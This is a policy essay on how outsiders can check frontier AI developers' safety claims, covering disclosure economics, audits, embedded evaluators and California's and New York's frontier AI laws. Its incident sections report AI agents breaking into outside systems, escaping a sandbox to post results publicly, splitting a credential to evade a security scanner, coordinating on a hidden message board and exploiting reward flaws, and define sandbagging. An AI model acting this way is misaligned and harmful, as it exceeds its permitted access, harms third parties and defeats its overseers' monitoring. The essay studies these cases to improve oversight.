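# Verifying the safety claims of frontier AI developers: disclosure, outside access and audits, or trust in their word

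## What do AI developers claim about safety, and what would it take to check a claim?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write text and code, answer questions and carry out long tasks for a user. OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) are the best known. Meta, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek also train models at or near this level. The cutoff for "frontier" is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent checks on the industry, counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best.

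Frontier AI developers tell customers, governments and the public that their models are safe enough to train, use and sell. A safety claim is a statement that a model, a safeguard or a company practice keeps a named risk within a stated bound. The developer holds most of the evidence for its claims, such as training records and test transcripts, so outsiders who want to know whether a claim is true must either trust the developer or get access to that evidence.

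### Where the claims appear

A developer's safety framework lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. The first appeared in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and at the Critical level it also requires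 safeguards during development. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a second framework to show how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice, and kept the older one as the foundation.

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, but practice varies. DeepSeek's card for its v3.2 model did not mention safety tests before release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether the company had skipped the tests or had run them without disclosing them.

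Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues for an overall level of risk from its models taken together. They come out every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and the August 2026 edition was 186 pages long.

The claims in these documents fall into five kinds. Capability claims are about what a model can do, such as plan a cyberattack. Behaviour claims are about what it tends to do when nobody has asked for harm, such as whether it deceives its users or works around its instructions. Safeguard claims are about the protections around a model, such as trained refusals and classifiers (separate programs that scan conversations and block dangerous ones). Security claims are about preventing theft, especially of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has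 them run it. Conduct claims are about what the company itself does, for example that it ran the tests it promised and would have held the model back if they had gone badly.

An evaluation, meaning a test run on a model, can supply evidence about capability, behaviour and safeguards, but it is of little use for finding out whether a manager overruled the safety team. That is one reason Brundage and colleagues separate evaluation, which measures or characterises something, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. An audit, which may include both, is an independent check of a developer's claims or conduct against a stated standard, using evidence that the public cannot see.

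### One claim taken apart

A developer might claim that its model gives novices no meaningful help with a biological weapon and that its safeguards hold. Real thresholds use similar terms. OpenAI places the High level for biology where a model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to anyone with a basic technical background, compared with the tools available in 2021. Before anyone can test such a claim, someone has to define "novice", "meaningful" and the baseline, and the company that defines these terms can also change them. Anthropic's trigger for novel weapons used to cover models that can "significantly help" threat actors and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported. Anthropic says that its models may give relevant actors significant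 uplift and still fall short of the new trigger.

With the terms fixed, five things must hold.

Checking a safety claim requires knowing whether the developer tested the model it released. Training produces a series of saved versions, or checkpoints, and the version testers receive may differ from the one that goes on sale. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI stated that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. A result from an early checkpoint alone would be weak evidence about the product if the company kept training the model after the test. Only the company's version records can link a test result to a product, so testers who access the model over the internet have to trust the company about which version they are using.

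Testers must have brought out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. If a model refuses a question about a pathogen, testers can't tell whether it could have answered. They therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer trains to answer any request, even a harmful one. A model may also sandbag, meaning that it recognises a test and underperforms, and reading its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before an answer) can expose this. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a check in which experts ran their own biological scenarios on helpful-only versions of two products and scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. The novice scores are expert opinion, which is useful but weaker evidence than testing novices directly.

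Outsiders can gather some of the evidence on elicitation themselves, but most cannot do the most demanding work. To find out how dangerous malicious users could make its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained the model adversarially, using infrastructure that few organisations outside the large developers have. It asked outside assessors to review its methods and results, not to repeat the work. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, classes such reviews as confirmation, in contrast to tests in which assessors apply their own methods.

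The results must also have been reported in full. Readers know only about the tests the company chose to publish, and outside testers may not be free to share their own results. Under the contract terms that OpenAI published in November 2025, testers submit their work for written approval before publication, and output from unreleased models counts as confidential. Full reporting must also include enough of the reasoning for readers to judge it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion about automated research, in part because it relied on a survey that was too small and too coarse.

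The safeguards tested must be the ones in use. The August 2026 risk report describes a real failure of this kind. From May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. An internal setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the raw transcripts were the only record of the exchanges a reviewer could have checked. Anthropic later searched them and found no clearly concerning misuse. Even a flawless test of the classifiers during those eleven months would have missed the gap, because the fault lay in where they ran. Evidence of this kind exists only in the company's configuration files and logs. Outsiders can attack the public product, but that doesn't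 show them whether the safeguards run on internal routes to the same model. A single test setup also can't check both halves of the invented claim. OpenAI (2026) noted in August that some outside cyber evaluations deliberately lower the safeguards to measure raw capability, and so do not show how the public version ordinarily behaves.

Finally, the developer must have followed its framework when it decided to release the model. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group reviews the capability and safeguard reports, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to the leadership. Evidence of whether this happened is in drafts, minutes and people's memories. Some of it surfaces by accident, as when court testimony revealed that OpenAI's safety committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. When and why it made the requests remain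 unknown, according to the *Sept 2026 update* (2026) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that follows the company's governance.

If any of the five fails, the announcement is unsupported, even if it is true. A claim could also meet all five and later prove wrong, since test results may not hold in real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test settings.

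### Who could look, and at what

Outsiders can obtain some of the evidence on elicitation and on the public product's safeguards without much help. Only the company can provide the version records, unpublished results, internal configuration and deliberations. The ways of checking a claim differ mainly in how much of that material outsiders get to see.

| Option | Who looks | At what | When | Who hears the result |
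|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's word | The developer's own staff | Whatever the developer decides to examine | When the developer chooses, usually around a release | Everyone, in the developer's wording |
| Compulsory publication | Regulators, researchers, journalists, competitors | Documents that the law requires, such as a safety framework | On dates or events that the law sets | Everyone, minus redactions |
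| Outside testing | Specialist organisations or government institutes, by agreement | The model, sometimes with safeguards off or with its chain of thought visible | Mostly shortly before release | The developer first; the public often through a summary in the system card |
| Audit | An independent auditor working to a stated standard | Models, internal records, security arrangements, staff interviews | At intervals, and after major changes or incidents | Board and executives in full, sometimes a regulator; the public in summary |
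| Embedded evaluator | A small outside team working within the company | Internal systems, unreleased models and conversations with staff, within agreed limits | Over weeks or months, including during training | The developer; the public through a report that the developer may redact |
| Government inspection | Officials with legal powers | Whatever the law lets them demand | When the law allows, whether or not it suits the developer | The agency, and the courts if it acts; the public as the law provides |

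The rows overlap in practice, and two of them may differ only in legal footing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute are government bodies, but they count here as outside testers because they test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements, as described in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The evaluators, who are from METR, resemble bank examiners more closely in their placement and access than in their authority, because METR is at Anthropic by the company's consent.

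Terms also vary within a row. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions (Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months; another, Transluce, has a six-week engagement and may not publish results about internal-only models (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi). OpenAI will also choose which of its staff Apollo may speak to, one of the objections in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In September, both companies and four others signed a White House accord that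 promises work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", a phrase that could describe three rows of the table. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits, so that readers can tell how deep a check went.

Glass-house transparency, the fullest form of openness, goes beyond the last row. It lets outsiders see the models, evidence and decisions inside a company, before and after release. Even METR's access at Anthropic falls short of this, because customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits.

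A developer can show an outside reviewer more than it shows the public. In its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic removed passages that might aid misuse or reveal commercial secrets, but it showed METR all of the removed text and asked it to comment on whether the removals were appropriate. Brundage and colleagues defend such arrangements, arguing that many details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. But the public then has to trust the auditor, and learns only what the auditor is free to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what auditors could publish as recently as 5 October 2026, according to two people who spoke to Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*); both companies dispute or qualify the account.

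### Models in use before release

A developer may use a model for its own research and coding well before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. This is called internal deployment, and a safety check timed to the public launch will miss it. Anthropic's August report disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", somewhat more capable than the company's Mythos 5, which it had no plans to release and had not put through its full set of pre-release tests. Models used this way can do harm inside the company. After examining several developers, METR judged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that their internal AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", though not to make them highly robust. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave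 two reasons for strengthening its monitoring and containment at every stage of training: its own agents had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and there was early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

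## When can a developer's own word be believed?

One reason to trust developers is that their staff are usually the first people able to notice that an unreleased model is misbehaving. They know how they trained the model, and they can read its chain of thought and search the logs of every test. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the cybersecurity evaluation its agents were taking at the time. It also found that 93% of the tasks the agents had discussed with one another came from those 198 (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). These figures do much to explain the breach, because they suggest that agents stuck on tasks that may have no solution went looking for answers elsewhere. An outside tester with a few weeks' access to the model would probably have missed the pattern.

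Staff can also act at once, without a warrant or a contract. Anthropic began searching its own test transcripts for similar break-ins on 23 July 2026 and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). OpenAI had earlier suspended its researchers' access to a model built to work alone for long periods, for reasons given in its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). In one case the company had told the model to post its results only to an internal chat channel, but the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the isolated environment it ran in) and posted them on a public website. In another it split an access credential into two pieces so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed this behaviour. The company wrote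 new ones based on the failures, added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and then restored limited access.

Lying also carries risks, since a company caught in a false safety claim can lose customers and staff and can face lawsuits and, in some places, fines. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the week the company published its technical report on the breach, and that other states had asked it to preserve documents.

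The best evidence for trusting developers' word is the damaging information they have published about themselves. OpenAI reported that its training may have encouraged the behaviour behind the breach, since some agents had received rewards after exploiting flaws in their environment. Anthropic's disclosure is more striking because quite possibly nobody would have found out otherwise. Its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed.

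Developers sometimes tell the truth even when it hurts them. Whether a listener should believe a particular statement is a separate question, which economists have studied for more than forty years.

### Evidence and cheap talk

In 1981, Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, both argued that sellers will reveal what they know even if no law makes them. Suppose four developers hold certified safety scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30, which they can publish or withhold but cannot alter. If all four keep quiet, customers assume each has the average score, 60, so the developer with 90 does better by publishing. Customers then assume an average of 50 for the other three, so the developer with 70 publishes too. That lowers the assumed average for the last two to 40, and the developer with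 50 publishes. Only the developer with 30 still has a reason to keep quiet, and customers can work out its score from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

The argument assumes that nobody can fake a score and that customers know each developer has one. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that if a silent seller might simply have no evidence, a seller with bad evidence can stay silent and be mistaken for one with none. Frontier AI often fits Dye's case better than Grossman's and Milgrom's, as with the DeepSeek system card that did not mention safety tests. A developer may also have a good reason to stay silent, since a detailed account of how it guards its model weights might help a thief.

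Economists call a statement cheap talk if nobody can check it and the speaker gives up nothing by making it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), showed that cheap talk can still inform a listener to the extent that the two want the same thing, and that it becomes vaguer as their interests diverge. A developer and its customers both want to avoid a catastrophe, so its warnings carry some information. But every developer wants customers to think its model is safe, whether or not it is, so an uncheckable claim of safety carries very little.

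A system card mixes evidence with claims that outsiders can't verify. Findings by outside testers may be hard evidence, but the developer can still choose which ones to include. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say over which outside findings go into its system cards, although testers may freely publish work they do independently on the released model.

### How much a safety claim should change a listener's mind

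An invented example shows how little an unchecked claim can be worth. Imagine 100 developers, 80 of them safe. The safe ones always say that they are safe. Of the 20 unsafe ones, 18 say so too, which is 90%. A customer who hears the claim is dealing with one of 98 developers, of whom 80 are safe:

80 / (80 + 18) ≈ 82%

Before hearing anything, the customer would have put the chance at 80%. The claim has added less than two percentage points.

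Now add a check that exposes half of the false claims and never accuses a safe developer. Nine of the 18 fail it. A claim that survives comes from one of 89 developers:

80 / (80 + 9) ≈ 90%

A mediocre check has cut the risk of being wrong from about 18% to about 10%. Checks help most where people have the least reason for confidence to begin with. If the customer had started at even odds, the claim alone would have raised their confidence from 50% to about 53%, and the same check would then have raised it to 69%.

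The check may do more good by deterring false claims than by catching them. If only ten of the 20 unsafe developers still risk the claim once they know about the check, and half of those fail it, a surviving claim is right about 94% of the time. If the check also failed one safe developer in ten, a surviving claim would be right about 89% of the time, hardly less than before, but eight safe companies would have been wrongly accused. Developers therefore have a fair reason to care who does the checking.

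The example holds even if no one lies. A developer that sincerely but wrongly believes its model is safe makes the same claim as a fraudulent one, and the customer is equally badly off. Fear of scandal or lawsuits may reduce lying, but it reduces honest mistakes only if it makes the company look harder for problems. Most of the failures of 2026 look more like mistakes than lies.

### Promises on paper

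In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies on matters such as testing, the security of model weights and public reporting. Apple signed in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whether the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken verbatim from the text, and looked for documents in which each company showed that it had met them. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 75.6% and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

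OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, and the mean was 53.3%. The evidence stops at the end of 2024, so this is not a ranking of current practice.

The scores also measure documentation. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company kept its promise, though it may have done so without publishing anything. Except on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof. High scores can also mislead, since many of the fourteen companies that scored 100% on marking AI-generated audio and images did so because they made no models that produce either.

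All 16 companies documented what their models could do, information that also helps sell the models. Only Anthropic documented a programme for detecting insider threats, and 11 companies scored zero on the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average for weight security as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results; the company scores they describe fit the lower figure. Companies have more reason to be secretive about security than about other topics, but at least one company met each of the security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves. Two years after the first companies signed, the public still could not tell whether many of the promises had been kept, because the White House had not set up a way to monitor them.

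A company can also keep a promise for years and then withdraw it. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to contain a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped it. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pledge to pause is harder to keep when rivals are close, and that is the situation for which Anthropic removed it. The company made the change openly, but anyone who had treated the old pledge as a forecast of what Anthropic would do in a close race was wrong.

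OpenAI's framework had a different weakness. It left the safeguards for models at the Critical level to a later update, due before any model reached that level. In September, Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had placed its Astra model at that level for cyberattacks without having made the update. OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise the framework and was meanwhile adding protections and slowing some training. Those protections may have been good, but because OpenAI had not specified the safeguards in advance, outsiders had no standard to hold it to.

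### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

Three incidents offer a harder test, because they show what developers knew, when they knew it and how soon they told anyone. The dates below come from the two companies' own accounts and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Dates for the Australian case also come from Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which drew on documents tabled in November.

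| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the victim learned of it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Main intrusion from 11 July | Alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face made on 20 July | By 16 July, through its own detection | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations during tests | Earliest in April | 24 July | Notices sent on 27 July; two of the three reached by 30 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
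| OpenAI agent enters a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | In OpenAI's records by 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, from the prime minister |

In the Hugging Face case, the victim found the intrusion, contained it and published the news before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI disclosed its role a day after making the connection, but it had been slow to respond to earlier signs. By the company's own timeline, an agent first left a note for other agents on an improvised message board on 12 May, and another agent reached the internet without permission on 26 May. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the message board, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, Axios reported. When the agents' activity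 crashed an internal server in early July, the security team rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board, and let the evaluations resume. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling that response did not know about the board or understand what it meant.

In this case, some of OpenAI's own people knew things that the organisation did not. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its benchmarks ran in "a highly isolated environment" and that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The claim about internal discovery was true of the alert on 19 July, but the claim about isolation is hard to reconcile with the later timeline, in which agents had been getting out through the same software-package service since May. OpenAI had labelled its findings preliminary, and it corrected much of the account in August, but readers in July could not tell what was missing.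 Even the outside investigators whom OpenAI invited could examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

A claim can be true and still mislead. On 20 July, the day OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, it published its account of the long-running model and wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access to the model. That statement may well have been correct, but it covered only one model under one new set of controls. A reader who took it to describe OpenAI's unreleased models in general would have been badly misinformed.

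Outsiders kept making discoveries after the August report. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought it looked like probing for a way in, but saw no sign that it had succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event. Its report had covered the theft of one user's credential, but the probing appeared to go further, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. The same article, by Reuters, cites two people familiar with a separate attack on RubyGems, a software repository, who said that OpenAI's employees realised their AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group,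 had found it.

Anthropic did better on disclosure but worse on detection. It published the breaches six days after finding them, but the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments, both wrongly believed that the models had no internet access, and Anthropic had told the models so. It looked for breaches only because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident two days earlier. Its review of 141,006 test runs found six that involved a breach. Axios reported that Meta also said in the following weeks that its models had hacked real systems during tests. The sequence resembles unravelling, in which one company's disclosure makes it harder for others to stay silent, although it started with an attack that the victim had already made public.

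Of the three cases, the Medicare breach is the strongest reason not to rely on a developer's word. On 28 July, in an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI said it would continue to notify the owners of affected services directly. The Medicare breach was in its records by 12 August, but it didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, at least 29 days later, in an email to a public tip-off inbox, according to Information Age. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. His government took another two weeks to tell the public. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

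### A model OpenAI held back

The news about self-restraint was better four days after Albanese's announcement, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

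Shelving a finished model is stronger evidence than any statement of principle, because it gives up revenue and leaves room for competitors, and a company that ignored its own tests would have had no reason to do it. In the invented example, this decision corresponds to the two unsafe developers in 20 that do not claim to be safe. It shows that such cases exist and that OpenAI's internal tests can stop a launch.

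OpenAI's decision does not show how often they do so. The company made it after a summer of break-ins, when state attorneys general were already asking for documents, and might have decided differently in a quieter year. Outsiders do not know what result would have been good enough, or whether earlier models with similar results went on sale. Not For Private Gain noted that Zico Kolter, who chairs the company's safety committee, testified in court that the committee had met no pushback when it asked for delays. His testimony is encouraging, but it is also the company's own account.

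### What to take on trust

Admissions that damage the company are the most credible, because developers have little to gain by inventing them. They are best treated as a minimum, since outsiders added so much to OpenAI's account. A developer's interpretation of what it admits is less credible. Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment (whether it acts as its makers intend). The misconfigured internet access supports that interpretation, but in four test runs Anthropic's Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it was attacking was real and carried on, which is evidence against it. Readers can accept the facts in an admission and wait for an independent assessment of what they mean.

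Readers can also reasonably believe claims that outsiders could easily disprove, such as how a released product answers a dangerous question. Customers need not run the test themselves, because others who did would soon expose a false claim. Reports that a model is very capable call for more caution, because capability attracts customers. These reports are more convincing when making them puts the company at a disadvantage, as when a developer places its own model in a category that requires tighter restrictions.

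A statement that something did not happen is only as reliable as the search behind it. OpenAI's finding about patient records may be right, and the Australian government can check it against its own logs. When no victim has logs, or none knows it is a victim, the public depends entirely on how thoroughly the company searched. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had the relevant transcripts for months without searching them thoroughly enough.

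Claims about internal controls have a poor record. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had stressed the importance of monitoring the models it uses internally, yet acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters had a similar gap. Even a truthful description of either safeguard would have been falsely reassuring.

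A developer's word is weakest when it is a promise that the developer can change on its own. Anthropic kept its pause pledge only until competition made the pledge a disadvantage. Despite OpenAI's assurance that it would notify affected services, the Australian government did not hear of the breach until at least four weeks after the company logged it.

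## What does compulsory publication reveal, and what does it leave out?

A developer will find a promise harder to drop if the law requires it to publish and keep that promise. California became the first US state to put this idea into a frontier AI law with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. That bill included mandatory audits and a power to prohibit some releases, according to Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026). SB 53 has neither. In February 2026 its author, state senator Scott Wiener, said it was too soon to judge the law and that audit rules could return under the next governor (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*,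 2026).

### Who must publish, and what

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later training counts towards the total, so the law covers a developer that uses 7 × 10^25 operations on a model's first training run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Most of the demanding duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

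The law deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

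A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal deployment. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. All frontier developers must include basics such as the release date and intended uses. Large ones must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

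These rules address a weakness of the voluntary system. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* recounts that in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A large developer can no longer lawfully do either with a model above the threshold. Silence is also easier to interpret, because a large developer in California must publish a summary of what its assessments found and must say so if it used no outside evaluators. This weakens Ronald Dye's point that a seller with bad evidence can pass for one with none.

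The developer still decides what the assessments consist of. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that developers have no duty to reduce the risks they disclose. This slightly overstates the problem, because a developer must apply the safeguards it promises in its framework. But the developer writes the framework and can rewrite it. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The law requires a company to explain such a change but still allows it to abandon the safeguard.

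### What only the state sees

In SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party. A developer does not have to publish a report on a model that it uses only for its own work, however capable the model is. Its framework must describe in general terms how it manages the risks of internal use, but it sends only summaries of its assessments of those risks, in confidence, to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The public knows about Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 because Anthropic described it in a risk report, a kind of document that SB 53 does not require.

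Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. California's public-records law does not cover the incident reports or the summaries of internal risk. From January 2027 the office will publish an anonymised, aggregated account of the incidents each year. Early in 2026 the office had posted contact details but no official reporting system, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

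The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of model weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk.

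Most of the break-ins of 2026 fit this definition poorly. As far as is publicly known, they killed or injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars of damage. The deception clause might apply to the OpenAI model that split a credential in two to get past a security scanner, but OpenAI would be the first to judge whether catastrophic risk had materially increased. SB 53 also doesn't require a developer to tell the victim. If the Medicare breach had counted as a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have had to inform an office in California but not the Australian government, unless lives were in danger.

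### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original text with a version that closely follows California's law, often word for word.

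| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | More than 10^26 operations | The same, if developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Large developers | Revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Safety framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten |
| Changes to the framework | Published with a justification within 30 days | The same |
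| Report at release | Summaries of risk assessments and results | The same |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of concluding, or having reason to believe, that an incident has occurred |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | The same |
| Summaries of internal risk | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
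| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | A dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Redactions and false statements | Allowed on listed grounds; prohibited if material | The same |
| Ownership | No filing | A statement at least every two years, naming holders of 5% or more if the company is private |
| Power to add duties | No general power | The office may add reporting or publication requirements |
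| Employees who report dangers | Protected from retaliation | No provision in the act |

The two incident deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. California's runs from when a developer discovers an incident, but the law does not define "discover", so Mondaq advised companies to decide for themselves what it means. In the Hugging Face case, a lawyer could date OpenAI's discovery to 20 July, when the company connected the attack to its agents, or to late May, when an internal team first noticed some of the behaviour. New York's deadline runs from when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a slow internal inquiry delays it less.

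New York's rule-making power may matter more in the long run, because if developers publish documents with little detail, officials there can require more without a new statute.

### "Trust but verify"

The reasoning behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto and which proposed a "trust but verify" approach. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain it more fully in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, starting from what they call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Developers have much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions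 and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies then verify the companies' claims.

The case for trusting developers to design their own tests is fairly strong. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, described the law as a flexible framework that companies can fill in as best practices develop. OpenAI's own tests missed the behaviour of its long-running model, and a list of tests set by a legislature in 2025 would very likely have missed it too.

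SB 53 is much weaker on verification. The law itself gives officials no right to inspect a model or demand the test records behind a summary, and it does not require an audit. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident reports that developers send it, and the attorney general can sue. Stanford Law School concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intentions", but that managing catastrophic risk would require verified compliance.

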